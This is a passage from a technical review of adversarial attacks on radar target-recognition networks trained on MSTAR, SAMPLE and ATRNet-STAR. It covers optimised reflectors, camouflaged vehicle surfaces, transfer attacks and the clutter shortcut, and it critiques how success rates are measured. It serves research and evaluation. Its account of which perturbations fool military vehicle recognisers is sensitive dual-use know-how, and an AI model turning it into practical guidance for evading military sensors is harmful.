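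Some of these figures changed considerably between versions of the paper. The 2025 version reported 65.8% for four optimised reflectors, 10.3% for random ones and 88.3% for eight. For views 90° apart, it reported 52.5%, which fell to 37.0% in the revision. Both versions show a large gap between optimised and random arrangements, but differences of a few points may mean little.

"Unknown angle" also mostly means unknown azimuth here. MSTAR has images of only three of the ten vehicles, the 2S1, BRDM-2 and ZSU-23-4, at depression angles of 30° and 45°. The other seven appear only at 15° and 17°, so the test provides little evidence about attacks on them when the radar looks down more steeply. That change in angle also makes recognisers less accurate without any attack.

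All the images of a vehicle also show the same physical scene. The attacker optimises the arrangement on some of these images and tests it on others, so the arrangement is never tested after the vehicle has moved to different ground. A real attacker would need comparable images of their own vehicle, either from flying a similar radar around it or from simulation.

### When the network is unknown too

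Lemeire and colleagues also optimised arrangements on each of five networks and tested them on the others. In this test, the attacker knows neither the network nor the viewing angle. All five networks are convolutional and were trained on MSTAR images.

Arrangements optimised on A-ConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, compared with 69.1% for A-ConvNet itself. Lemeire and colleagues suggest that AlexNet is more sensitive to this kind of change, which may explain the higher rate. With other surrogates, success fell when the victim was a different network.

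MobileNetV2 was the hardest model to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker used. In the 2025 version, its error rate was low even when the attacker optimised the reflectors on MobileNetV2 itself, while ResNet50 and DenseNet-121 were fooled more than 80% of the time in the same white-box setting. Poor transfer can therefore explain only part of MobileNetV2's low error rates. The architecture does not resist all attacks, however, because universal patterns computed from simulated vehicles fooled another MobileNetV2 about 75% of the time.

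These results suggest that an attack can still work when the viewing angle and target network are unknown, if the surrogate and target are trained on the same collection of images. They don't cover an attacker whose surrogate is trained only on simulated images of vehicles. On SAMPLE, that restriction alone cut the success of digital attacks by about half. No experiment seems to have combined simulated-only training with an unknown angle and a physical perturbation.

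### Changing how the vehicle itself reflects

The attack in *SAR-AE-SFP*, mentioned earlier for its gradient estimates, makes the surface of a simulated vehicle reflect more like the surrounding ground, without adding objects to the scene. The simulator RaySAR produces all training and test images at a depression angle of 15° and azimuths one degree apart. Eight convolutional networks and two transformers, each trained on 70% of these images, correctly classified all of the remaining 30%. This test is easy because most test images have a training image only one degree away in azimuth.

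For each classifier, the attacker optimised the surface of a T-72 tank over 36 views, 10° apart, then tested it on 360 views, 1° apart. Average success over the ten classifiers ranged from 84.17% for azimuths of 0–59° to 48.00% for azimuths of 120–179°, even though the attacker had optimised over views from all sides. *SAR-AE-SFP* suggests that the simulated sensor's position made the classifiers more sensitive on one side of the vehicle. If so, part of this variation comes from the simulation and might differ with a real radar.

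The attack's success also varied widely between classifiers. On the 36 views used for optimisation, it fooled the convolutional networks 82% of the time on average, but a vision transformer only 17% and a Swin transformer 31%. Each classifier's rate is based on 36 images, so a single image changes it by almost three points.

*SAR-AE-SFP* reports that surfaces optimised for one network also fooled others, sometimes more often than they fooled the original network. It attributes this to complex networks overfitting the background speckle, which would make them sensitive to changes in contrast between vehicle and ground.

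A simpler explanation is that the attack removes information. A vehicle that reflects like its surroundings is harder for any network to recognise, and probably for a template matcher or a human analyst too. The paper compares the optimised surface with random changes, which had almost no effect on nine of the ten classifiers, but not with a surface that is less reflective all over. That comparison would show whether the attack exploits a weakness of neural networks or works as ordinary camouflage.

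Ruan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested a closely related attack, SAR-SPA. The table compares the two attacks' success rates on a ResNet50.

| Vehicle | *SAR-AE-SFP* | SAR-SPA, Ruan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BRDM-2 scout car | 100% | 98% |
| 2S1 howitzer | 97% | 96% |
| ZIL-131 truck | 86% | 33% |
| T-72 tank | 83% | 87% |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 19% | 46% |
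| BTR-60 transporter | 0% | 84% |

*SAR-AE-SFP* suggests that the BTR-60 resisted every attack because its outline and texture differ so much from those of the other vehicles. The 84% in the later test makes this doubtful. Each vehicle's results seem to depend on the simulation, the version of the attack and the individual trained network. The T-72, for example, was the hardest vehicle to hide with the universal pattern tested on MSTAR but one of the easier ones here.

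The transformers' resistance was more consistent. Across seven vehicles, SAR-SPA averaged 71% on the eight convolutional networks and 23% on the two transformers. An attacker who expected a convolutional network but faced a transformer might do much worse, even with a surface that worked from every side.

### Knowledge of the radar

An attacker who doesn't know the angle may still need to know the radar well. SAIPAS requires accurate estimates of the system's specifications, and Lemeire and colleagues assume a particular imaging mode, polarisation (the orientation of the radar wave's electric field) and focusing algorithm. They expect the method to work with other systems if the attacker adapts the simulation, but they don't report how much the attack's success falls when the attacker's estimates are wrong.

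The jamming attack by Zhou and colleagues also takes the radar's imaging parameters as an input, and it searches for a separate signal for each image, so its success rates don't apply when the angle is unknown. In another test, on aircraft images, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time with each of four polarisations. But each polarisation had its own trained network, so the test doesn't show whether a signal designed for one polarisation would work with another.

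### No flight test

All these success rates come from simulated changes to the echoes. SAIPAS's model of the reflectors builds on a method that agreed closely with laboratory data. But the simulation omits the waves that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle's hull, and those waves could make the attack stronger or weaker.

The simulation also ignores shadowing, so a reflector counts as visible even where the vehicle would block the radar's view. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the range of angles covered. With three reflectors, which can't cover every azimuth, success was 28 points lower than with four. This gives a rough idea of how much gaps in coverage could reduce success. Neither limit applies to *SAR-AE-SFP*, because RaySAR models multiple bounces and shadowing, but its classifiers were never tested on a measured image.

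Other difficulties would arise only in the field. Lemeire and colleagues mention deviations from the planned flight path, rough surfaces and background clutter. Their method also assumes precise placement, and the search may choose positions that obstruct the vehicle's moving parts or sensors. Once the vehicle moves relative to its background, the arrangement is no longer optimal and would need readjusting.

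In 2025, Lemeire and colleagues wrote that no one had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR recogniser. In their revised paper, they still describe SAIPAS as validated only in simulation, and no measured test appears to have followed. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) present a newer attack on networks that locate objects in larger radar scenes, but they claim only strong potential for physical realisation.

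Engineers have used a drone-borne SAR to test a metasurface that suppresses echoes. The experiment measured how well the material hides an object from the radar, not whether a network would mistake a visible vehicle for another type.

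## What does a high score on MSTAR show?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted networks trained on MSTAR. Recent networks classify about 99% of its test images correctly. This accuracy does not prove that they can tell the vehicles apart, because the ground around each vehicle also predicts its class, and a network can classify most of the images correctly from the ground alone.

### How the ground came to predict the class

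MSTAR's training and test images are unusually alike. *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues, 2022) points out that both sets show the same individual vehicles on the same patches of ground, recorded by the same radar on successive flight passes. Camus and colleagues add that the vehicles kept the same configuration and that the azimuths are almost identical. If a bush stands next to a vehicle in the training images, it will probably be there in the test images too.

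Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* that all the MSTAR images of a class often share one background. The background can therefore help a network identify the class, which it could not do if every vehicle had stood on the same spot. The backgrounds are all flat grassland, but grass reflects radar differently depending on its height, density and water content. The details of the collection that might explain the differences between backgrounds are not public.

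Researchers knew of this problem long before anyone attacked a SAR network. Shaya traces this awareness to Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, who found that several recognition methods scored well by using the clutter that the training and test images share, and who warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it classified over 40% of test images correctly. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list background correlation first among MSTAR's flaws and add that cropping the chips doesn't reliably remove it, because the crops may still contain some ground. Even so, Liu and colleagues report that more than half of SAR recognition studies still use MSTAR.

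### How much does each part of the image contribute?

Belloni and colleagues blanked out parts of the image to see how far accuracy would fall. It fell from 98% to 33% without the clutter and to 27% without the vehicle. Removing either part eliminated most of the accuracy, so this test can't separate their contributions.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divide it with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and shares out a team's winnings among its members. The "members" here are three regions of the chip: clutter, vehicle and shadow. Let v(T) be the network's score for the true class, before conversion to a probability, when the regions in the set T keep their pixels and noise replaces the others. The Shapley value of region i, out of a set N of n regions, is

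φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

summed over every set T that leaves out i. This is the average amount that region i adds to the score over all the orders in which one could restore the regions. For the clutter C, with vehicle V and shadow S, it comes to

φ_C = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)].

The three values add up to the difference in score between the whole chip and a chip of pure noise. Li and colleagues then convert each value to a share of the total.

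Li and colleagues also tested one possible reason for the clutter's contribution. The ratio of a vehicle's average brightness to that of its surroundings differs between classes, from 9.3 decibels for the BTR-70 to 16.7 for the ZSU-23-4 in the training images. The ratios are nearly the same in the test images, at 9.4 and 17.3. They retrained the networks after rescaling the clutter in each training chip so that the ratio varied randomly within the same narrow range for every class. The table shows the results for two of their eight networks.

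| Network | Training images | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | Original | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| A-ConvNet | Clutter rescaled | 6.6% | 69.6% | 23.8% | 90.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Original | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Clutter rescaled | 45.3% | 30.4% | 24.2% | 95.2% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny was the most accurate of the eight networks and also relied most on clutter. Rescaling removed most of the clutter's contribution for A-ConvNet but very little for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Li and colleagues conclude that large networks can also memorise the clutter's texture, which rescaling leaves intact. For the four classes with the lowest brightness ratios, the vehicle's pixels on average lowered A-ConvNet's score for the correct class.

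Replacing a region with noise produces an image unlike any the network has trained on, and another kind of filler could give different shares. The brightness ratio depends on the vehicle as well as the ground, since a more reflective vehicle has a higher ratio on the same ground.

### Recognition with the vehicle blanked out

Shaya avoids the problem of unfamiliar images by training and testing on images with the same part missing. In one version, a square of zeros covers the vehicle, and in another, zeros cover everything outside the square. The network is a ConvNeXt-Small pretrained on photographs, and each result is an average over three training runs.

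| Test images | Whole chip | Vehicle blanked out | Only the square around the vehicle | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The network that scored 73.3% on MSTAR received only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide around a blank square of 96 × 96 pixels. With a smaller blank square of 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy was almost the same, at 74.9%. Stray parts of the vehicle or its shadow are therefore unlikely to explain the result, because the smaller square would have left more of them visible. Shaya also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, so the vehicle's brightness could not affect the rest of the image through the scaling. The network was probably using the texture of the ground or features of particular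 places.

Liu and colleagues designed ATRNet-STAR partly to avoid MSTAR's link between vehicle and background, and recorded it in five scenes. Yet Shaya's network reached 63.3% accuracy with the vehicle blanked out, about 25 times the rate expected from guessing. The position of the blank square alone does not explain this result. It varies because the vehicles are not always in the middle of the chip, but a network given only that position reached just 5.2%.

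The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles within a scene only occasionally, to save time and money. The standard test also splits the images at random, so pictures of the same vehicle in the same spot can appear in both the training and test sets.

The high scores for the square around the vehicle don't prove that the vehicle alone is enough. On ATRNet-STAR the square has 6,400 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle has about 2,000, so more than two-thirds of the square is typically ground or shadow. Heiligers and Huizing provide better evidence. They cut out MSTAR vehicles along their outlines and still reached 97.2%, although the shape of the outline may have helped. The vehicle seems to contain enough information for a high score on MSTAR, but a high score doesn't show whether a network used that information.

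### When the scene changes

The last row of the table comes from ATRNet-STAR's official scene-change test. The network trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then classified images from a city, a factory and woodland. Its accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but 22.8% on images from the new scenes. Liu and colleagues had found similar results for ten other networks, which scored between 12.9% and 33.6%. The best of these, HDANet, also learns to separate the vehicle from its background.

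Removing most of the background raised accuracy in the new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background was misleading the network. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may come from the ground still visible in the square. The vehicle's own image also changes, because buildings can cast radar shadows over it and nearby trees can add reflections. Learning from clutter is therefore only part of the reason networks fail in new scenes.

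Peng and colleagues tested a milder change on MSTAR itself. They kept each vehicle and its shadow but replaced the surrounding clutter with clutter from larger scenes recorded by the same radar. This lowered the accuracy of six networks by 48 to 73 percentage points. They then trained the networks to respond in the same way to each original image and a copy with blank or noisy clutter. After this training, replacing the clutter lowered accuracy by at most 4.8 points, while accuracy on the original test images fell by no more than 1.3 points.

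Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the experiments with SARATR-X, the public network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. With the vehicle blanked out, it reached 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than the ConvNeXt. On whole chips, it was about as accurate as the ConvNeXt in familiar scenes and less accurate in new ones, at 16.8%.

Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned to represent ground texture well because it was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of radar images, but did not test this. The experiment covers only one such network and one way of fine-tuning it. If the finding holds more widely, two developers who start from SARATR-X may end up with recognisers that both rely strongly on clutter.

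### When the viewing angle changes

MSTAR's standard test also changes the depression angle by only two degrees. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's averages for larger gaps are 57% at 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. They cover all 14 ways of choosing one, two or three training angles from the four available, and every network trained on 230 images per class.

Training at more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. At a gap of 15°, average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Networks generalized worst to the steepest angle, 60°. Those trained without 60° images scored at most 41.6% there, whereas networks trained only at 30° or only at 45° scored 71 to 72% at the other of the two.

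In another experiment, the network was trained on images of all 40 vehicle types at 15° but only 30 types at 60°. When tested on 60° images of the other ten types, it classified 9.0% correctly and assigned 89.5% to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. When trained with no 60° images, it classified 22.4% of the same images correctly. Shaya attributes this to the network using the look of a 60° image as a clue to the class, much as it had used clutter.

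These errors occur without an attacker, so a test of an attack at an unfamiliar angle has to report the network's error rate on unaltered images. Otherwise, the test will count errors that would have happened anyway as successful attacks. MSTAR has too few images at steep angles to provide much evidence about this error rate.

### Why a shared shortcut could help attacks transfer

How well an attack transfers depends on how closely the surrogate's and victim's gradients align. Most pixels in an MSTAR chip show background clutter, so if both networks have learned to associate bright grass with the BTR-70 and dark grass with the ZSU-23-4, their gradients will tend to align across thousands of pixels.

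The usual perturbation budget of 16/255 is large compared with the differences in clutter between classes. In the images that Li and colleagues used, the clutter around the ZSU-23-4 in the test set has an average brightness of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 16/255 to every clutter pixel would raise this to 0.140, which is brighter than the average training clutter of the D7, T-62, ZIL-131 and T-72, and equal to that of the 2S1.

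Networks react strongly to such changes. Peng and colleagues brightened the clutter in their test images by 3 decibels, or 41%, and the accuracy of the six ordinary networks fell by 35 to 73 percentage points. If their images had the same scale as those of Li and colleagues, this changed the average clutter pixel by about 14 grey levels, close to the usual limit of 16. Brighter pixels changed by more. The change required no gradients, surrogate model or queries.

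If a shared shortcut explains much of the transfer on MSTAR, the same attack would do worse against a recogniser trained on images of other terrain. That recogniser would associate different clutter with each class, or ignore clutter altogether, so the part of the perturbation aimed at MSTAR's grass would not help to fool it.

The experiments show that many MSTAR networks rely on clutter and that changing the clutter causes errors. This reliance may explain why attacks transfer, but that is an inference. In the closest direct test, by Kim and colleagues, perturbations to the clutter transferred far better than perturbations to the vehicle. A shared reliance on clutter would produce this result, but so would the clutter's larger area.

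The Shapley results cast some doubt on Kim and colleagues' explanation, which assumes that a network relies most on the vehicle. In MVGGNet, a SAR network with a VGG-style design like their surrogate's, clutter contributed 34.2% of the score and the vehicle 33.0%.

Other results suggest that attacks can transfer without a shared shortcut. The TAN attack transferred well even though it placed most of its perturbation on the vehicle. The universal attack built from simulated vehicles is clearer evidence. Its surrogates trained on images of every vehicle on the same three kinds of ground, so they could not use the ground to identify the class. Yet the best pattern fooled networks trained on MSTAR far more often than random noise did.

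The victims' reliance on clutter could still have made that attack easier, even if the surrogates did not share it. Both that study and the clutter experiments by Peng and colleagues tested ShuffleNetV2, MobileNetV2 and A-ConvNet. In the attack study, ShuffleNetV2 was the most sensitive to random noise, MobileNetV2 came second and A-ConvNet was unaffected. In the clutter experiments, replacing the clutter reduced their accuracy by 73, 65 and 48 points respectively. The two orders could easily match by chance with three separately trained networks, but the match suggests that some "attack success" on MSTAR comes from disturbing the clutter in almost any way.

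No one appears to have published a decisive experiment on whether the clutter shortcut explains transfer. Researchers could train surrogates and victims both with and without the shortcut, for example by using the paired images of Peng and colleagues, and then perturb either the clutter or the vehicle by the same total amount. If the shortcut explains transfer, clutter attacks should work well only when both networks have learned it. Repeating the attacks with the vehicle on new ground would show how much their success depends on the scene.

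### Could MSTAR make attacks look too weak?

A recogniser that gets only 23% of images right in new scenes is already failing, so an attacker might need to do very little. Even its correct answers may be marginal enough for a small perturbation to change. Parking the vehicle on unfamiliar ground might be more effective than any calculated pattern. On MSTAR, changing the clutter alone reduced networks' accuracy about as much as many transfer attacks do.

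This matters only if someone deploys such a recogniser. A military developer would presumably test it on varied ground and improve or reject it, though the test scenes might resemble the training scenes too closely to reveal the problem, as they do in MSTAR. Errors caused by a new scene are also hard for an attacker to control, since they may make a truck look like a tank or affect one vehicle and not the next.

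Tests on MSTAR could also understate the danger of attacks that alter only the vehicle. These attacks are the most realistic kind, and Ye and colleagues require their added reflectors to lie on the vehicle, partly because they expect a stronger effect there. The unaltered clutter around the vehicle still helps a network trained on MSTAR choose the correct class. A recogniser that ignored clutter would lack this help. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, training without the clutter shortcut raised the vehicle's share of A-ConvNet's score from 54% to 68%, so the same change to the vehicle might do more damage to a network trained this way.

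Attacks on the whole chip probably look stronger against MSTAR networks than they would against a recogniser that ignores clutter, because much of the perturbation lands on clutter. Attacks on the vehicle alone may look weaker. No published study has measured either effect, and a recogniser that relies on some other shortcut could behave differently.

### Which conclusions MSTAR can support

| Conclusion | Does an MSTAR experiment support it? |
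|---|---|
| A small perturbation can mislead a SAR network that is accurate on ordinary images | Yes. This holds whether the network relies on the vehicle or the clutter |
| One attack transfers better than another between the same trained networks | Yes, under those conditions. The order might change on other ground if one attack relies more on clutter |
| An attack works by changing how the network interprets the vehicle | Only if the experiment separates the vehicle from the clutter |
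| An attack would succeed equally often against a recogniser trained elsewhere | No. The surrogate and victim share vehicles, ground and radar, which an attacker can't count on |
| An attack works at steeper depression angles | Only for three vehicles, and only up to 45° |
| Fielded recognisers are easier, or harder, to mislead than MSTAR networks | No. The known biases could push the result either way |

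Studies could reduce some of these limits with little extra work. Shaya recommends reporting accuracy with the vehicle blanked out and with only the vehicle visible, which takes two extra training runs. A study of attacks could also brighten the clutter uniformly, within the same perturbation budget as the attack, and report how often that alone fools the victim model. If the calculated perturbation did little better, its success would be better evidence that the model uses clutter than that the attack is strong.

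## Can success rates from different papers be compared?

Two experiments with universal perturbations, run by overlapping teams, seem to contradict each other. In both, the attacker trained surrogate models on simulated radar images, used the algorithms DF-UAP and CosSim-UAP to compute a single pattern limited to 16/255, and added it to measured images. In *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, the patterns fooled networks trained on MSTAR 58.4% and 62.4% of the time, averaged over eight surrogates. In the later study by Peng and colleagues, patterns from one surrogate fooled networks trained on SAMPLE 28.2% and 25.7% of the time.

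Success rates were higher in the MSTAR experiment, where the attacker had simulated different vehicles from the ones the victim models recognise. In the SAMPLE experiment, the attacker had simulated the same vehicles in the same poses. Taken at face value, the rates would mean that worse simulations make better attacks. The better algorithm was also different, with CosSim-UAP ahead on MSTAR and DF-UAP ahead on SAMPLE.

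### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the gap comes from the victim models. Uniform noise with the same limit fooled networks trained on MSTAR 26.7% of the time and those trained on SAMPLE 0.1% of the time. Architecture doesn't explain this difference, because noise fooled ShuffleNetV2 73% of the time when it was trained on MSTAR but never when it was trained on SAMPLE. MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 showed a similar contrast.

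One simple way to allow for the noise is to subtract the noise's success rate from the attack's. Another is to then divide the difference by the share of images still classified correctly with noise, which assumes that every image misclassified with noise is also misclassified with the pattern.

| | DF-UAP, MSTAR | DF-UAP, SAMPLE | CosSim-UAP, MSTAR | CosSim-UAP, SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 58.4% | 28.2% | 62.4% | 25.7% |
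| After subtracting noise | 31.7 points | 28.0 points | 35.7 points | 25.6 points |
| Success on images that noise leaves correct | 43.2% | 28.1% | 48.7% | 25.6% |

Subtraction removes most of the gap for DF-UAP, while the second method removes about half. Neither paper reports which images the noise fooled and which the pattern fooled, and we would need that to choose between the two methods. Both may also correct too little, because noise with the same limit per pixel is probably weaker overall than the computed patterns.

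The experiments differ in many other ways.

| | MSTAR experiment | SAMPLE experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Eight architectures | One ResNet-18 |
| Images attacked | 1,000 new images, 100 per class | All 1,345 images used to train the victims |
| Azimuths | All sides | 10° to 80° |
| Victim's input | 88 × 88 pixels for most networks, with random crops in training | 64 × 64 pixels, with no alterations in training |
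| Optimising the pattern | 5 passes through the data, learning rate 0.1 | 20 passes, learning rate 0.01 |

Any of these differences could have affected the success rates. A 64 × 64 input has 47% fewer pixels than an 88 × 88 one, so if the gradient at each pixel were equally large, the same limit would allow only about half the increase in loss. Networks may also have wider margins on images they trained on, which would lower the SAMPLE rates. The higher learning rate may have pushed more pixels to the limit and made the MSTAR patterns stronger. The single surrogate is a less likely cause, because the choice of surrogate made little difference to CosSim-UAP on MSTAR.

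None of these explanations has been tested. An experimenter could begin by applying each set of patterns, resized to fit, to both sets of victim networks. If the MSTAR networks were easier to fool with both sets of patterns, the cause would lie mainly in the victims. Peng and colleagues have released their code and model weights, so half of what this experiment needs is already available. Retraining the victims with one setting changed at a time would then narrow down the cause.

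### Which images count as successes?

Papers use at least three denominators to calculate success rates. Peng and colleagues divide the number of misclassified images by the total number tested. Lemeire and colleagues count only images that the victim model classified correctly before the attack. The MSTAR experiment uses only images that all eight victim models classified correctly.

If a is the victim's accuracy before the attack and s is the share of correctly classified images that the attack changes to a wrong class, the rate over all images is

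a · s + (1 − a),

assuming that images the victim already misclassified stay misclassified. The table shows the result for an attack that changes 30% of the correct answers.

| Accuracy before the attack | Rate over correctly classified images | Rate over all images | Rate over all images if the attack does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30% | 31% | 1% |
| 70% | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| 22.8% | 30% | 84% | 77% |

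The choice between the two rates hardly matters on the standard MSTAR test, but it matters a great deal when the victim model is about 70% accurate, as Wan and colleagues' networks were on ships, and even more at the 22.8% accuracy Shaya measured in unfamiliar scenes. Readers can convert roughly between the two rates if a paper gives the accuracy before the attack.

Using only images that every victim model classifies correctly makes the models easier to compare, but it leaves out the images that are hardest to classify. Those are probably the easiest to push over a class boundary, so leaving them out may lower the success rate. Adding a weak network to the comparison would remove more images and could change the success rates for all the other networks.

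Papers can also weight classes differently when they average success rates. Lemeire and colleagues calculate a rate for each class, then average the ten rates. Peng and colleagues average over images, so the M548, a tracked carrier with 178 images, counts almost twice as much as the BTR-70, which has 96. This could shift the average noticeably if some vehicles are much easier to hide than others, as they were in the MSTAR experiment.

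### Budget, resizing and selection

Small changes in the perturbation budget can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. With a ResNet-34 trained on synthetic SAMPLE images, the translation-invariant attack succeeded 27.4% of the time at 16/255 and 54.5% at 24/255.

Some attacks have no comparable budget. Lemeire and colleagues limit the number and size of their reflectors instead of the change to each pixel. MSTAR images have only a relative brightness scale, so the researchers had to choose how bright a reflector would appear. They set the peak of a 30 cm reflector at half the average maximum brightness of the vehicles. A different choice would have changed the attack's strength even with the same reflectors.

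Resizing can weaken a pattern after the attacker has applied the limit. The MSTAR experiment used bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, to fit patterns to networks with different input sizes. A new pixel halfway between one at +16 and one at −16 gets 0. If every pixel had an independent random sign, interpolation at random positions would leave about two-thirds of the pattern's root-mean-square size. A smoother pattern would lose less. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* suggests that resizing may explain why A-ConvNet resisted the patterns best. Computing a pattern at A-ConvNet's own input size would test this.

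An experimenter can also raise the reported success rate by testing on the victim models and then choosing the best result. The 64.6% in that paper's abstract is CosSim-UAP's rate with its best surrogate, about two points above its average across surrogates. For GD-UAP, the best surrogate is 11.5 points above the average. An attacker without access to the victims can't choose a surrogate this way, so the average over plausible surrogates is a better estimate of the success rate they would achieve. The range across surrogates also matters, because a real attacker may have only one try.

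Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the settings for TEA, their method for improving a surrogate, with a rule that uses only synthetic images. They reported a success rate of 47.4%. A later check found a setting that reached 56.3%, but an attacker could not have identified it.

Success rates also depend on the search method. In the revised version of their paper, Lemeire and colleagues compared four methods for placing reflectors, giving each the same number of evaluations. Success rates ranged from 35.0% for Bayesian optimisation to 63.6% for a genetic algorithm, with differential evolution at 48.6%. They then tuned the genetic algorithm and reached their headline rate of 69.1%. They do not describe keeping back separate images for the final test, so some of the gain from tuning may come from choosing settings that happened to suit these images.

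### Near-duplicate images on both sides

Training the surrogate and the victim on identical images gives the attacker an advantage, as the SAMPLE experiment showed. Training each model on a separate half of the measured images would reduce this advantage only a little if the halves were nearly the same.

MSTAR images of a vehicle are often only a degree or two apart in azimuth, and Shaya describes such neighbours as near-duplicates. If an experimenter randomly assigns three-quarters of the images to training and the rest to testing, about 94% of test images (1 − ¼ × ¼) will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The network is then tested largely on views that are nearly the same as those it was trained on.

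*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) splits MSTAR this way. Its attack bends the image instead of adding a pattern to it. It divides the chip into a 3 × 3 grid and moves the point at the centre of each cell, and a smooth interpolation called a thin-plate spline shifts the pixels in between. The middle point, where the vehicle is, may move only slightly, but the eight outer points may move further because the attack is meant to exploit the network's reliance on the background. The attacker chooses the movements by following the gradient of the loss.

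Zhang and colleagues call direct access to the victim impractical and describe computing the attack on a surrogate instead, but their main results are white-box, with each network serving as both surrogate and victim. In those results, SRAW succeeded 78.6% of the time on average and PGD 73.0%. TAN, the generator attack by Du and colleagues, succeeded 86% of the time on networks other than its surrogate. A reader who compares only these rates might conclude that an attacker does better without access to the victim.

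The white-box rates are also surprisingly low, given that PGD with full access fooled a ResNet-18 on 99.6% of SAMPLE images. Zhang and colleagues don't give the pixel limit they used for PGD. If they measured image quality on the full 256-level scale, their figures imply a typical change of about 7 grey levels per pixel for PGD and 8 for SRAW. SRAW did better than PGD on two measures of visual similarity, but its pixel changes were no smaller.

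Splitting a dataset randomly into training and test images could raise or lower an attack's success rate. If the victim model classifies near-copies of its training images by wide margins, those images would be harder to attack. But in a transfer test, the surrogate and victim would both have trained on near-copies of the attacked image, which might make their gradients more alike and help the attacker.

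Other studies have similar overlaps. Lemeire and colleagues split MSTAR 70/20/10 into training, validation and test images, but attack images from the full set, including those used to train the victim models, to keep the views closely spaced. The official 40-class split of ATRNet-STAR is also a random 70/30 division.

A better split would keep all images of one physical vehicle on the same side. Among the usual ten MSTAR classes, this is possible only for the BMP-2 and T-72, which have three vehicles each. For the other classes, an experimenter could assign each block of azimuth angles to one side and discard the images between blocks. This would separate the near-duplicates, but it would also make recognition harder, and both sides would still contain the same patches of ground.

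### How precise is a rate from 100 images?

Suppose an experimenter tests two arrangements of reflectors on 100 images each, and they succeed on 31% and 40%. The standard error of a success rate p from n independent images is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 4.6 points for the first arrangement and 4.9 for the second. If the two sets of images are separate, the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.9²), or 6.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 9-point difference runs from about −4 to +22 points, so the test doesn't show which arrangement is better. Each arrangement would need about 225 images for a difference of this size to equal two standard errors.

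Testing both arrangements on the same 100 images can make the comparison more precise. Images that both arrangements fool, or that neither fools, say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number that only the second fools and c the number that only the first fools. The standard error of the difference is then

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

All three rows of the table are consistent with success rates of 31% and 40%. The last column gives the p-value from an exact McNemar test, which is the probability of a split between b and c at least this uneven if the two arrangements were equally good.

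| Fooled by both | Only by the first | Only by the second | Standard error of the difference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19 | 28 | 6.8 points | 0.24 |
| 25 | 6 | 15 | 4.5 points | 0.08 |
| 31 | 0 | 9 | 2.9 points | 0.004 |

The same two rates can therefore be weak or strong evidence, and readers can't tell which unless the paper gives b and c, or the result for each image.

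Testing more victim models on the same images adds less information than the same number of independent results would, because an image close to a class boundary in one network is often close to it in others. For example, if eight victims tested on 100 images gave 800 independent results, a success rate of 40% would have a standard error of 1.7 points. If the average correlation between two victims' results on the same image is r, the variance is 1 + 7r times as large. The standard error is then 3.7 points at r = 0.5 and 4.9 at r = 1, the same as for one victim.

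Images of the same vehicle are not independent. In the MSTAR experiment, testing 1,000 images on eight victim networks gave 8,000 results. If these were independent, the standard error of CosSim-UAP's 64.6% success rate would be half a percentage point. But the rates for the ten vehicles ranged from 16% to 97%. If these vehicles were a random sample of vehicle types, the standard error for the average over all types would be about 10 points. The same calculation across the eight networks gives about 5 points for the average over architectures. These estimates are rough because neither the vehicles nor the networks are random samples, but they show that adding more similar images would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

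Training adds further variation. Peng and colleagues repeated the first stage of TEA with different random seeds and found that chance had an important effect on the final result. If a study trains each network only once, we can't separate the effect of an attack or architecture from the effect of that training run.

### Guidance on testing transfer

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues argue that the usual test, with a limit of 16/255 and any wrong answer counted as a success, overstates transfer because large perturbations can succeed simply by damaging the image. They propose four controls:

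- Use a limit of 4/255 for the main test.
- Require a chosen class in a second test at 16/255.
- Test transfer between ordinary and robust networks of the same architecture.
- Use only images that all the networks classify correctly before the attack.

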